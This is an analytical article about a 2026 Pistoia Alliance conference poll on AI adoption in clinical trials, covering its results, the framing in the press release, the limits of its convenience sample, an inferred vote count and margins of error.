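# The Pistoia Alliance poll on AI in clinical trials (2026)

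## The poll, its organisers and the clinical trial background

In May 2026 the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit consortium of life sciences companies and institutions, polled the audience of a London conference about artificial intelligence (AI) in clinical trials, which test treatments on people. The five multiple-choice questions covered where AI will make the most difference over the next three to five years, what stands in its way, whether it has paid for itself so far, and how companies use health information that patients produce outside trials. Half of respondents named trust or regulation as the biggest barrier, a figure that combines two separate answers. The Pistoia Alliance used this figure in the headline of its press release on the results, *Half of clinical trial professionals cite trust and regulatory gaps as barrier* (2026).

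The vote took place at a panel discussion with medicines regulators, who saw the results live. According to *What Pistoia Alliance's AI Poll Reveals About Industry Readiness And Regulatory Confidence* (Upton and Proch, 2026), the poll was meant to capture how industry felt, while the panel provided the regulators' view. Becky Upton is the Alliance's president. Abby Proch, who interviewed her, is executive editor of Clinical Leader, a trade publication on clinical trials.

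The Alliance issued its press release on 28 May. Beaney (2026), in *Clinical trial experts cite trust and regulatory uncertainty as AI barriers*, reported the main figures for the trade site Clinical Trials Arena the same day. The results document, the Pistoia Alliance's *AI Adoption Within Clinical Trials* (2026), gives all five questions and the share of respondents who chose each answer. Its page in the Alliance's online library, the Pistoia Alliance's *AI Adoption in Clinical Trials* (2026), is dated 1 June. The interview followed on 17 July as a commentary on the May vote. Every poll percentage in it had been public for seven weeks, but it adds Upton's description of who took part and some examples of how companies measure their returns.

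The Alliance routinely runs polls like this. On 29 April the Pistoia Alliance (2026) had released figures from its European conference, where respondents saw regulatory teams as the main beneficiaries of AI and just 1% saw value in using it in the wet lab (bench work with chemicals and cells).

### The Pistoia Alliance

The Pistoia Alliance is named after the Italian town where representatives of AstraZeneca, GSK, Novartis and Pfizer conceived the organisation at a conference in 2007, according to a background note in Lab Bulletin. The note gives 2009 as the year of incorporation, but the Alliance's website gives 2008.

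The Pistoia Alliance now has more than 200 members, including 18 of the 20 pharmaceutical companies that spend the most on research and development (17 according to some of its other pages). Its published member list also includes IQVIA and Parexel, which run trials for other companies; software vendors such as Benchling; the publisher Elsevier; universities; and patient groups such as the Cystic Fibrosis Trust. According to the Alliance's *Become a member*, pharma companies can help set common requirements for their key vendors, and vendors can build customer relationships.

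Companies pay annual dues of between $8,000, for firms with sales under $5 million, and $60,000, for the largest. The price list includes notice of a 5% rise from July 2025. Dues came to $2.335 million in the year to June 2025, according to the Pistoia Alliance's annual report, *Collaboration Delivered* (2025). Running the organisation and its programmes cost $3.70 million, of which 57% went on projects, 30% on membership development and marketing, and 13% on management and infrastructure. Dues therefore equalled a little under two-thirds of spending. Members also pay for individual projects. For example, a large pharma company pays $10,000 for a seat on the steering group for one of the Alliance's data communities.

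Baber and Escudier (2026), in *Pistoia Alliance Portfolio*, describe how the Alliance's projects start. Someone proposes an idea and finds supporters, who work out what it would deliver and who would benefit. Roundtables and outreach then bring in more companies, and the idea becomes a project once members fund it and agree a charter and plan. Most of the portfolio concerns research data and laboratories, with clinical trials a smaller but growing part. In July 2026 the Alliance listed ClinSilico as a new initiative with two Cambridge partners, Cambridge University Health Partners and the Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine. Its planned subjects include patient recruitment tools, AI agents for trials, and digital twins, which are a model's predictions of how particular trial participants would fare on the control treatment. Upton told Proch that the poll would help direct future projects.

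The Alliance calls its work "pre-competitive", meaning that rivals share the cost of solving problems when the solution gives none of them an edge over the others, and keep their competitive data to themselves. One of its projects, the Pharma General Ontology, supplies agreed terms for basic concepts such as "clinical study" and "clinical study site", so that companies, their contractors and regulators can exchange data without first translating one another's labels. Companies don't gain sales by having their own definitions of such terms, and they all lose time when the definitions conflict.

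The term "pre-competitive" has no standing in US competition law. Contreras (2016), in *Pre-Competitive Collaboration in the Biopharma Industry*, pointed out that neither the courts nor the enforcement agencies had ever recognised pre-competitive activity as immune from antitrust challenge, and that regulators see a risk whenever competitors collaborate, however early the stage. The Alliance has a narrower, statutory protection. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026) records its registration as a cooperative research venture. Under specified circumstances, registration can limit a successful antitrust plaintiff to actual damages, where US law would normally allow three times as much. The Alliance first filed in May 2009 and files again when its membership changes.

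### The Congress and the panel

The conference was the first Clinical Trials Technology Congress, held at Kings Place, a concert and conference venue in London. FounderNest's *Clinical Trials Technology Congress*, an entry in a company database, gives the dates as 19 and 20 May 2026. Dan Schell (2026), in *My View*, put attendance at nearly 200. Schell is chief editor of Clinical Leader, which sponsored the event, and he conducted an interview on stage.

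The organiser, Open Pharma Research, already ran a conference on laboratory technology, the Lab of the Future Congress. Clinical Leader's *Interview With The Organizers of Clinical Trials Technology Congress* presents the new event as an extension of that conference to trials. The Alliance supported the laboratory conference when it launched in 2019, as Bioscience Today's *Lab of the Future Congress* reported at the time. The new event's sessions at Kings Place covered AI-assisted trial design, the transfer of data from hospital records into trial databases, European rules on digital tools, and social media listening, which means collecting and analysing public online posts to learn about patients' experience.

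Three European regulators sat on the panel with Thierry Escudier, who leads the Alliance's clinical portfolio. Andrea Manfrin is Deputy Director, Clinical Investigations, at the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Lisbeth Bregnhøj inspects trials for the Danish Medicines Agency, and Gabriel Westman is head of AI at the Swedish Medical Products Agency. According to Upton, the agencies were open to AI and wanted companies to approach them early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose decisions matter to almost every large drug company, had no one on the panel.

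### Who does what in a clinical trial

Suppose a company has developed a tablet for heart failure and has finished testing it on cells and animals. To test it on people, it becomes a *sponsor*, the company or institution that starts a clinical trial and is responsible for it. Its staff write a protocol, which sets out who may take part, what treatment each group receives, what doctors will measure and how statisticians will compare the groups. Most sponsors hire *contract research organisations* (CROs), firms that run parts of a trial for a fee.

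Before anyone takes a tablet, the regulator in each country has to authorise the trial and an ethics committee has to approve it. The sponsor or its CRO meanwhile chooses the *sites*, the hospitals and clinics that enrol, treat and follow the people in the trial. An investigator, usually a doctor, runs each site. The investigator's team looks for patients who fit the protocol, explains the risks and asks for consent, and a patient who agrees becomes a *participant*. Finding enough willing patients who qualify is often the slow part. In a typical late-stage trial, a computer then randomly assigns each participant to the new tablet or to a control group, which gets a placebo or the existing treatment.

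Over the following months, the sites record blood tests, symptoms and side effects, which go into the sponsor's database. The sponsor or CRO checks the records and sends the site a *data query*, a question about a missing, inconsistent or implausible entry, such as a systolic blood pressure of 12 where the participant's last reading was 120. The site then corrects or confirms the entry. A large trial produces thousands of these queries. If the trial plan needs changing, the sponsor writes a protocol amendment, which may require fresh approval. Once the last participant has finished and the sites have answered the last query, the sponsor locks the database, statisticians run their analysis, and writers assemble the documents for the application to the regulator for permission to sell the drug.

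Companies usually run several trials of a treatment. They check safety and dose in a few dozen people in phase 1, look for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients in phase 2, and try to confirm the benefit in hundreds or thousands in phase 3.

The regulator also sends *inspectors*, who visit sponsors, CROs and sites and use the records to reconstruct what happened. An audit, by contrast, is an examination by the sponsor, a contractor or the institution itself, according to the definition reproduced in Global Health Training Centre's *ICH GCP R3 Glossary*. Inspectors pay close attention to who changed what. Schell heard Bregnhøj list sponsors altering data without the investigator's approval among the failings that inspectors commonly find. The need for that approval will matter to anyone who wants to use software to clean a trial database.

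### Good Clinical Practice

Inspectors apply *Good Clinical Practice* (GCP), the international standard for running trials. *Good clinical practice*, a page from Ireland's medicines regulator, the HPRA, describes what sponsors, investigators and others must do to protect participants' rights, safety and well-being, and how the standard secures the integrity and credibility of the data. The text comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on technical requirements for medicines. Individual jurisdictions then put it into effect.

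The current version, E6(R3), is the third revision and was still being phased in when the audience voted. ICH's regulatory members endorsed its principles and its first annex, on standard trials, on 6 January 2025, according to the version history in ICH (2025). Those parts took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025. In Britain, the amended trial regulations came fully into force on 28 April 2026, three weeks before the Congress, according to the government guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*. A second annex covers less traditional designs, such as trials that participants partly complete from home or that draw on ordinary health records. ICH endorsed it on 3 June, two weeks after the Congress, and it takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Some of those who found regulation the main obstacle may have had these changes in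 mind, but the poll had no question about which rules they meant.

The revision also changed some vocabulary. The Association of Clinical Research Professionals' *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025) lists "trial participant" as the replacement for "subject" and "service provider" as the replacement for "CRO", a term the industry still uses.

### What "AI" covers in the poll

The results document does not define AI, and the poll's answer options cover very different kinds of software. The oldest kind is the statistical prediction model, which learns from past cases to estimate a number or a probability. A sponsor might use one to forecast how many heart failure patients a hospital will enrol by Christmas. Schell reported that a speaker from the drug company Bayer gave enrolment forecasting as an example at the Congress, along with AI-assisted protocol design, automated handling of data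 queries and real-time detection of risks. Digital twins are also prediction models, but they predict a person's health.

Language models work on text. They can draft sections of a regulatory submission or sort thousands of patients' posts by symptom, but they also make distinctive mistakes, such as writing a fluent sentence containing an invented fact. An agent is a language model with access to other software and permission to carry out a task in several steps. For example, it might find an odd entry in the trial database, compare it with the participant's earlier visits, and send a query to the site. The Alliance's annual report describes early work on a project to define what agents should do in clinical and preclinical settings and how they should interact.

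Regulators face the same range of uses. World BI Group's programme for another conference lists one talk by Westman on AI in clinical development, covering study design, site selection, patient recruitment, safety monitoring and the interpretation of trial data. A poor enrolment forecast delays the sponsor by some months and becomes apparent as soon as the real numbers come in. If an agent wrongly corrects a blood pressure reading, it alters the evidence the regulator will use to judge the drug, and perhaps nobody will notice. The poll had one question about barriers for all these uses, so a respondent who relies on forecasts every week but would never give an agent access to the database had to give a single answer for both.

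## The five questions and their full results

The Pistoia Alliance's results document has a chart for each question. The table below gives every answer, starting with the most popular, and shortens some of the questions slightly. ROI is return on investment, the net gain from a project divided by its cost. Patient-generated data come from outside trial visits, from sources such as apps, questionnaires or online posts.

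| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where will AI have the greatest impact on clinical development in the next 3–5 years? | Cleaning data, data analysis and insight generation | 48.3% |
| | Sourcing and engaging patients | 22.2% |
| | Preparing regulatory submissions | 15.6% |
| | Creation of digital twins/digital patient avatars as control | 12.4% |
| | Selecting investigator sites | 1.6% |
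| 2. What is the biggest barrier preventing wider adoption of AI in clinical trials? | Trust in AI-generated insights | 29.6% |
| | Integration with existing systems/system interoperability | 23.0% |
| | Regulatory and legal complexities | 20.7% |
| | Quality and availability | 16.5% |
| | Lack of internal skills | 10.3% |
| 3. Beyond marketing, how prepared is your organisation to use patient-generated data in clinical development decisions (e.g. social media listening)? | Actively using it today | 37.5% |
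| | Piloting or exploring use cases | 23.3% |
| | Aware of the potential but not prioritising | 16.2% |
| | Interested but unsure how to apply it | 13.2% |
| | Not considering it at all | 9.9% |
| 4. What is the primary value of social media listening in patient-focused drug development? | Understanding patient needs, monitoring sentiment and experience | 58.2% |
| | Improving patient recruitment strategies | 20.9% |
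| | Informing trial design and endpoints | 12.2% |
| | Identifying adverse effects or novel side effects | 6.3% |
| | Availability of real-world data | 2.5% |
| 5. What best describes your organisation's experience so far of ROI from AI in clinical development? | Early signs of ROI but not yet proven | 41.5% |
| | ROI expected but not yet realised | 23.4% |
| | Clear, measurable cost savings | 22.7% |
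| | No clear ROI to date | 7.6% |
| | Not using AI in this area | 4.9% |

The shares for each question add up to 100.1% because of rounding. This is consistent with each respondent choosing one answer, and the questions were worded for a single choice ("the biggest barrier", "the primary value"). The figures therefore don't include second choices. For example, a respondent who voted for poor integration but thought regulation almost as serious isn't counted in the figure for regulation.

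The chart label "quality and availability" almost certainly refers to data, though the word is missing. In the Upton and Proch interview, Upton named data quality among the concerns raised at the Congress, along with trust, interoperability and skills. Her list covers every barrier in the poll except regulation. She may have left it out because she was comparing trials with early research, where drug regulators have much less say.

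### How the Alliance arrived at "half"

According to the Pistoia Alliance's press release, trust and regulatory uncertainty were the biggest barriers, "cited by half of respondents". The Alliance got this figure by adding the shares for trust in AI-generated insights (29.6%) and regulatory and legal complexities (20.7%), which total 50.3%.

The headline sum of trust and regulation leaves out the second most common answer, integration with existing systems, which took 23.0% of the vote. Integration here means getting an AI tool to exchange data with the software a company already runs. Trust and integration would have given a larger total, 52.6%. The Alliance could also have added integration, data and skills to get 49.8%, and announced that half of trial professionals blame ordinary problems with IT, data and staffing. The gap between integration and regulation is small, and the Alliance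 did not publish the number of votes, so their order may not mean much. But the votes don't justify putting regulation in the headline and leaving integration out of the text entirely.

Grouping trust with regulation has some merit. The Alliance held the vote at a panel of regulators, and the two concerns overlap. A sponsor may distrust an AI analysis because its staff could not explain it to an inspector. Upton made a similar connection in the release, warning that "black-box models" create uncertainty for both companies and regulators. But integration also overlaps with trust. If a model draws on badly connected databases, with some visits missing and others duplicated, its users have good reason to doubt the output.

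The trade press slightly changed the meaning of the combined figure, which adds the three in ten respondents who chose trust to the two in ten others who chose regulation. Beaney reported that half of the experts cited trust and regulatory uncertainty as the major barriers, and Lab News' *Poll highlights trust and regulatory concerns over AI in clinical trials* has nearly the same sentence. A reader would naturally assume that the same people held both views. Neither article mentions integration.

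### The missing group with clear savings

The other prominent figure in the press release was the 42% of respondents "seeing early signs" of ROI. The Alliance dropped the last four words of the answer they chose, "early signs of ROI but not yet proven". According to the release, a further 23% expected a return but had not yet realised it. A reader with only these two figures might assume that the remaining third had nothing to report.

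Most of that third, 22.7% of respondents, chose clear, measurable cost savings, the most favourable answer on the list. The Alliance left this group out of the release and the key findings at the front of the results document. Proch repeated the 42% and the 23% in her question to Upton in July, and the savings group didn't come up then either. The omission is strange because the figure would have been better support than the 42% for the Alliance's own claim that AI is beginning to deliver value.

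With the missing group included, the votes support both a positive and a sceptical summary. Of the respondents, 64.2% reported either early signs of a return or clear savings. But fewer than a quarter reported a result they called clear and measurable, while 72.5% had unproven signs, an expectation or no clear return. The most favourable answer concerns cost savings and the others concern ROI, so someone whose company had used AI to speed up enrolment without cutting costs would have had no obvious answer to choose.

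### What the other questions assumed

The Alliance reported that 60% of respondents were already using, piloting or exploring patient-generated data. This figure combines the 37.5% who were actively using such data with the 23.3% who were piloting or exploring it. The sum is 60.8%, so the Alliance rounded down. The bigger problem is that the total counts a company that consults patients' posts before every protocol the same as one that has only discussed the idea.

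The question also didn't mention AI, so a company whose staff read patient questionnaires by hand could truthfully answer "actively using it today". Respondents may also have had different data in mind, because the question's only example was social media listening. Upton told Proch that this was only one part of the data, and listed digital health tools, patient-reported outcomes and patient support programmes as others. The separate question about social media listening didn't mention AI either, so two of the five questions in *AI Adoption Within Clinical Trials* were about a kind of data rather than AI.

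Respondents to the social media question chose the main value of listening from five benefits, with no option for people who think it has little value. Sceptics had to pick a benefit or not vote, so the 58.2% who chose understanding patients' needs and experience showed only that they preferred that answer to the other four. Escudier nevertheless said in the release that the data show pharma "recognizes the value of social media", and Lab News reported that more than half identified social media monitoring as a valuable way of understanding patients. The 37.5% who said they were already using patient-generated data would be better evidence for either statement, although that question wasn't limited to social media.

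The question about AI's future impact also had no answer for "little impact". Its most popular answer, at 48.3%, combined three jobs (cleaning data, analysing data and generating insights), while site selection, which drew 1.6%, was a single job. If the 48.3% had split evenly, each of the three jobs would have had about 16%, behind sourcing and engaging patients (22.2%) and roughly level with preparing regulatory submissions (15.6%). The published figure doesn't show how the responses would have split, and data cleaning alone might have come first by a wide margin.

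Upton described these three jobs to Proch as "natural early use cases". That may well be true of current practice, but the Alliance asked about the next three to five years, so a respondent who used AI only for data cleaning could still have voted for patient recruitment.

### Complexity and uncertainty

The Alliance also changed the wording of the regulatory answer. Respondents chose "regulatory and legal complexities". The Alliance called this "regulatory uncertainty" in the text of the release and on its download page for the results, and "regulatory gaps" in the headline. Both versions drop the word "legal". Legal difficulties can include contracts with software vendors, liability for mistakes and the privacy of patients' records, and a medicines regulator can't resolve all of those.

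Complexity and uncertainty are different problems. In *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* (2016), Muchmore, a law professor at Penn State, says the complexity of a legal requirement depends on how many determinations someone must make to apply it, and on how varied and difficult they are. Legal uncertainty is doubt about the content of the law, which Muchmore separates from doubt about how a judge, jury or agency will apply the law to the facts. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour leaves a driver in little doubt, but a driver under an equally short duty to drive at a "reasonable speed" may learn what it required only after the police have stopped the car.

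The same goes for a sponsor testing a heart failure tablet in six countries. If each country has its own form, fee and deadline, and publishes all of them, the sponsor faces a lot of complexity but very little uncertainty about what to do. A single rule requiring any AI tool in a trial to be "fit for purpose" would be simple, but if nobody had yet seen an inspector apply it, the sponsor couldn't tell whether 20 pages of test results would be enough or whether it needed 200.

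Reducing ambiguity can also make the law more complex. *What is 'Legal Complexity' in (Corporate) Law?* (Appermont, 2025) lists eight indicators of complexity, including the number of rules, how often they change and how heavily they refer to one another. Only one, determinacy, concerns how clearly a rule specifies what is required, permitted or forbidden. Appermont, who teaches economic law at Hasselt University in Belgium, points out that replacing an open standard with detailed rules may reduce ambiguity but make the law denser and more technical. According to Muchmore, adding detail increases certainty up to a point, then starts to reduce it.

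The remedy depends on whether a company finds the rules unclear or too numerous. Upton recommended early contact with regulators and wanted the two sides to "formalize AI guidance". Both would help a company that doesn't know what an agency expects. If a company knows the requirements but finds them too numerous, a new guidance document would add to what it has to read. Muchmore adds that the burden of complexity depends on a firm's resources. A large drug company can pay lawyers to work through the rules, while a small one may ignore them or drop the activity.

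The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is an example of uncertainty. It came out as a draft in January 2025, and in June 2026 the agency's website still listed it as a draft, marked "Not for implementation". A company can understand the whole draft and still not know what the final version will contain. Muchmore considers such doubt about future requirements qualitatively different from doubt about how existing ones apply. Changes in an agency's leadership can add to it. Two months after the vote, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the FDA's leaders had made it unclear how quickly the agency's own AI strategy would move forward.

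The Alliance's substitution may still be partly right. "Regulatory and legal complexities" was the only answer about regulation, so respondents worried about unclear rules would probably have chosen it too. The 20.7% who chose it presumably had uncertainty, complexity or both in mind.

### Confidence and readiness

None of the five questions was about confidence in regulators, meaning whether a company expects the agency to be competent and consistent and to keep to what it has agreed. The title of the Upton and Proch interview refers to "Regulatory Confidence", but Upton used the word "confidence" only to say that regulators need confidence in AI's safety and explainability.

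Other organisations have asked companies directly. No Patient Left Behind's *A Letter to FDA Commissioner Marty Makary* (2025) describes a survey of biopharma chief executives and regulatory affairs professionals in which 82% were worried about the FDA's ability to function. They complained of cancelled meetings, missed deadlines, the loss of experienced staff and reversals of plans the agency had agreed to. A company could have all these complaints and still find the written rules clear. A US health department spokesperson disagreed with the criticism in Fierce Biotech's *In letter to Makary, biotech CEOs push for FDA stability*, attributing apparent shifts in expectations largely to new data. The 82% also needs some caution, because No Patient Left Behind is a coalition that includes biotech investors and its letter does not give the number of respondents.

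People can also have more confidence in some parts of an agency than in others. Respondents to a survey by BioCentury (2025), a biotech news publication, rated FDA staff highly for effort but thought senior leaders were undermining them with politically driven decisions. Both surveys were about the FDA in general and did not focus on AI, and neither covered the British, Danish and Swedish agencies on the London panel.

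The interview's title also refers to "Industry Readiness", but only the question about patient-generated data used the word "prepared". A company may be very good at collecting patients' posts and still have no procedure for testing an AI tool before using it on a trial database. The Pistoia Alliance's April poll addressed readiness more directly. Of its respondents, 30% said their organisation had implemented an AI platform across the whole enterprise, and 69% lacked clear metrics.

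The barriers question included answers about skills and integration, which relate to readiness, but each percentage counts only the people who considered that barrier the biggest. Lack of skills was chosen by 10.3%, and some of the other 89.7% may have worked for companies with a severe shortage of skilled staff but considered trust a worse problem.

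## How far the audience's answers can be generalised

The votes came from the audience of one panel at one London conference, although the headline of the Alliance's press release was about "clinical trial professionals" in general. Survey researchers call such a group a *convenience sample* because the respondents were at hand and were not drawn at random from a defined population. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) lists speed, low cost and not needing a sampling frame (a list of the people in the population) among the method's advantages. Compiling such a list for everyone who works on clinical trials would be a large project, and the Alliance wanted figures it could show to three regulators on the spot.

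The votes alone can't show how the voters differ from everyone else. *Worse Than Spam* (2017), a paper on surveys of software developers, warns that some types of people volunteer more readily than others, and that some may be "particularly keen to please" the researcher.

### Who was in the room

The poll counted only people who attended a technology conference, went to the regulators' panel and chose to vote. Clinical Leader's *Delivering The Digital Future* (2025), the web page for the event's brochure, advertised "disruptive and enabling technologies" and exhibitors selling them, so trial managers who think AI is a fad had little reason to attend. The shares reporting returns from AI are therefore probably higher than they would be across the industry. The effect on the barriers question is harder to guess. People who have tried to install an AI tool know about integration problems, while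 many of those who distrust AI most may have stayed away, in which case 29.6% would understate how common distrust is.

Proch asked how far different groups were represented in the poll. Upton listed clinical operations leaders, pharma teams, technology providers, data specialists and regulators, but gave no numbers. The mix matters most for the two questions about "your organization", on patient-generated data and on ROI. A medicines agency doesn't develop drugs, so it has no return on AI in clinical development to report. A voter from a firm that sells social media listening software could truthfully answer "actively using it today" about the firm's own product. If 40 of 200 voters worked for vendors and 30 of those 40 gave that answer, the published share could still be 37.5%, but the share among the other 160 voters would be only 28%.

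The percentages also describe respondents rather than companies. If a large drug company sent five people and a small biotech sent one, the drug company's experience of AI counted five times as much.

### Voting from a list, in public

Audience members could only choose from the answers on the screen, and none of the five questions had an "other" or "don't know" option. Cost, for example, was not on the list of barriers, so someone whose company couldn't afford the software had to pick another answer or abstain. The voting tool may have caused this limitation. The Alliance has not named the tool, but staff at Slido, a popular one, confirmed to users as late as November 2024 that its multiple-choice polls couldn't include an "other" answer with space for text. Their replies appear under Slido's *Create and run a multiple choice poll* (2021).

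The same guide advises organisers to hide the results until enough votes are in, so that participants don't influence one another. The regulators in London saw the results live, but it isn't clear whether voters could watch the totals change before they voted.

If they could, the effect is uncertain. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) summarises two studies of Doodle, a website where people vote on meeting times. In 345,000 open polls, votes tended to agree with those before them, and in a set of 1.3 million, early voters had more influence on the outcome than late ones. Some of that agreement may arise because colleagues are free at the same hours. The paper also covers controlled experiments, which are better evidence of influence. Some participants voted for a leading candidate even though they preferred another, while others stuck to their preference.

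Classroom studies resemble a conference poll more closely. In *Does Displaying the Class Results Affect Student Discussion during Peer Instruction?*, 629 biology students answered questions with handsets, discussed them with their neighbours and voted again. For half of the questions, each class saw a bar graph of the first vote before the discussion. Among students who had started with a less common answer, 49% switched to the most common one after seeing the graph, compared with 33% of those who hadn't seen it. But Pearson's *Exploring Peer Instruction* found almost no difference when pharmacy and pharmaceutical science students with their own handsets saw the running totals while voting on chemistry questions. They got 61.5% of one set of questions right, against 60.3% for students who saw the totals only afterwards. In both studies the questions had correct answers, so a student might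 follow the majority because it was probably right. "What is the biggest barrier?" has no correct answer, and a respondent with no firm view might be easier to sway.

The regulators' presence could also have influenced the vote. In *Using Online Implicit Association Tests in Opinion Polling*, Smeaton, Lee and colleagues (2020) discuss socially desirable responding as one reason for inaccurate polls. This means that people give the answer they think others will approve of. A drug company employee may not want to blame regulation with an inspector on stage, although an anonymous vote would make that easier. The setting could also have made people more likely to blame regulation, because the session had them thinking about it and a complaint had an unusually good chance of reaching the right people. The published results don't show which effect was stronger, or whether either mattered.

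### How many people voted

The Alliance hasn't published the number of people or votes from which it calculated the percentages (the *base*). It probably had this number, since polling tools usually count votes. For example, Slido's *Hide the vote counter in polls* (2020) describes a live vote count that appears by default.

The percentages give some information about how many people voted. The least common answer to the first question, selecting investigator sites, received 1.6%, which under ordinary rounding means an exact share between 1.55% and 1.65%. One vote gives that share only with 61 to 64 voters, two votes only with 122 to 129, three only with 182 to 193, and four only with 243 to 258. None of these totals fits the other published shares. With 193 voters, for example, 42 votes for sourcing and engaging patients would round to 21.8% and 43 votes to 22.3%, but the published figure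 is 22.2%.

The smallest total that fits all five shares is 315 votes, split 152, 70, 49, 39 and 5. This total is inferred only from the Alliance's percentages, and the Alliance hasn't confirmed it. It is well above the "nearly 200" attendees that Schell reported for the whole Congress. The percentages for the other four questions don't fit a total of 200 or fewer either.

One possible innocent explanation is that respondents could choose more than one answer. Some tools then calculate each share from all the votes cast, so the shares still add up to 100%. In Poll Everywhere's *Multiselect for Multiple Choice Questions*, a customer complained that if one person selects two of three answers, each appears as 50%. In that case, the Alliance's "half of respondents" would be half of the votes. Suppose 200 people cast 315 votes on barriers, about 93 of them for trust and 65 for regulation. Anywhere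 from 93 to 158 people, or 47% to 79% of the 200, could have chosen at least one of the two. However, it would be odd to allow multiple answers to a question about the "biggest" barrier.

Some people may have voted twice, or voted without being at the Congress. In *Is it possible to vote several times same voter?*, a post on Slido's forum, Thomas L. (2024) reported casting two votes from two phones, though he was less sure the next day. A few double votes wouldn't explain the total, because even if all 200 attendees had voted, the first question would still have 115 extra votes. Schell's attendance figure may also have left out speakers or exhibitors' staff, which would explain part of the difference.

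A copying mistake is another possibility. The Pistoia Alliance's results document repeats the first question's chart and leaves the word "data" out of one of the barriers, so someone may well have assembled it in a hurry. But one wrong digit couldn't account for all five questions.

The percentages may have been rounded in an unusual way, and there is some independent evidence for this. Five shares rounded in the ordinary way add up to 100.1% about one time in five. In this poll, the shares add up to 100.1% for all five questions, which would happen by chance about once in 3,000 polls. The Alliance may have used software with its own rounding method, or averaged the percentages from two rounds of voting. If so, the calculation that produced 315 doesn't apply, and the true base could be below 200.

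Publishing the number of votes would have settled most of this. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires researchers to give the number of human responses when they release their results. They must also describe how they recruited respondents, what they did to prevent repeat voting, and any context likely to have influenced the answers, which here would include anything the panel had said before the vote. For a sample like this one, they must state that it wasn't random. The Alliance published the wording of the questions, each answer's share of the vote, and the place and month of the poll, which is more than many conference polls offer, but it left out the details listed above.

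AAPOR expects all survey researchers, including non-members, to follow its code, though the Alliance is not a polling firm. The current version of the code dates from June 2026, just after the press release. The Alliance has reported the approximate number of respondents to a survey before, announcing in September 2025 that "more than 200 experts" had answered its annual survey on laboratories.

### What the margins of error would be

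Even if 200 people had each chosen one answer and the Alliance had picked them at random from all trial professionals, the 95% margin of error for a share near 50% would be about 7 percentage points either way. The headline figure of 50.3% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 43% to 57%.

Ranking the barriers requires the margin for the gap between two answers. Score each respondent +1 for choosing the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for any other. The average score is the gap, *p₁ − p₂*, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

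√[(*p₁* + *p₂* − (*p₁* − *p₂*)²) / *n*]

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares and *n* is the number of respondents. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. The table shows the results for 200 respondents and for 315.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Margin, 200 respondents | Margin, 315 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration ahead of regulation | 2.3 | ±9.2 | ±7.3 |
| Trust ahead of integration | 6.6 | ±10.0 | ±8.0 |
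| Trust ahead of regulation | 8.9 | ±9.8 | ±7.8 |
| Data work ahead of patient recruitment (question 1) | 26.1 | ±11.1 | ±8.8 |

With 200 respondents, the order of the top three barriers could be due to chance. Establishing trust's 6.6-point lead over integration would take about 460 randomly selected respondents, and separating integration from regulation would take about 3,200. The lead for data work in the first question is too large to be due to chance, although that answer combined three jobs.

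Even these margins understate the uncertainty about the industry's views, because they cover only chance variation from random sampling and this sample wasn't random. AAPOR (2016) notes that the classical formula gives too small a margin for many, if not most, surveys of people, and that precision figures for non-random samples generally assume the estimates are close to unbiased.

The assumption that voters resemble trial professionals as a whole can be badly wrong. Suppose 20% of all trial professionals consider trust the biggest barrier, but they are twice as likely as others to attend and vote. They would make up a third of the voters, so the poll would overstate their share by about 13 percentage points. Doubling the audience wouldn't reduce this error if the same difference in turnout remained.

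The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out an exact formula for this kind of error, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews:

error = *ρ* × √[(1 − *f*) / *f*] × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that responded, *σ* measures how much opinions vary, and *ρ* is the correlation between holding an opinion and ending up in the sample. In a random sample *ρ* is close to zero. In the example above, if the 200 voters came from a population of 20,000, *ρ* would be only about 0.03. But because only 1% of the population voted, the square root would be nearly 10, and the error would be 13 points. The 200 votes would be about as accurate as a random sample of nine. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the general problem that more data can make us surer of a wrong answer.

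Attendees who didn't vote add to the uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski (2024) recommend that pollsters report a total margin of error, based on the largest average squared error that sampling and other problems together could produce. This can be much wider than the usual margin. For example, if 120 of 200 attendees voted and half of them named trust or regulation, the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the views of the 80 who didn't vote. But if nearly everyone present voted, the poll would be a good record of how that audience answered, with hardly any sampling error.

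### Who had an interest in the results

The Alliance's work is organising collaboration, which it presents as the solution in its press release. After describing the uncertainty about AI, Upton said that "this is exactly where the Pistoia Alliance helps", by convening working groups of drug companies, technology providers and regulators. Escudier called on pharma companies to fund and suggest clinical projects. A poll in which half of respondents named trust or regulation helps the Alliance make that request.

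The Alliance's interest in the results is a reason to rely on the full table of answers rather than on the answers it selected. That interest doesn't mean the Alliance shaped the results to suit itself. It also runs projects on data standards, so a headline about poor integration would have served it nearly as well.

Open Pharma Research, which organised the Congress, also benefited from the publicity. In the release, its director, Zahid Tharia, calls the event "a great start" and looks forward to the 2027 edition. The two organisations also run the annual laboratory survey together.

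In his May article, Schell disclosed that Clinical Leader sponsored the Congress and that he had a 15-minute slot on the programme. The July interview ran as a guest column under Upton's name. Proch asked a good question about who took part, but the column was a chance for the Alliance's president to explain her own poll, and nobody in it asked how many people had voted. Beaney had no obvious stake in the event, and the Clinical Trials Arena article was worded a little more carefully than the Alliance's headline, attributing the result to half of the experts "asked in a recent survey".

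### What the poll can still be used for

Some surveys don't need to estimate what a whole population thinks. Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels* reported that an AAPOR task force made this point about online panels of volunteers, and it applies to conference polls too. A show of hands was a reasonable way for the Alliance to give three regulators a quick impression of an audience that works with AI in trials. The regulators could follow up on the spot, for instance by asking which rules people found complicated.

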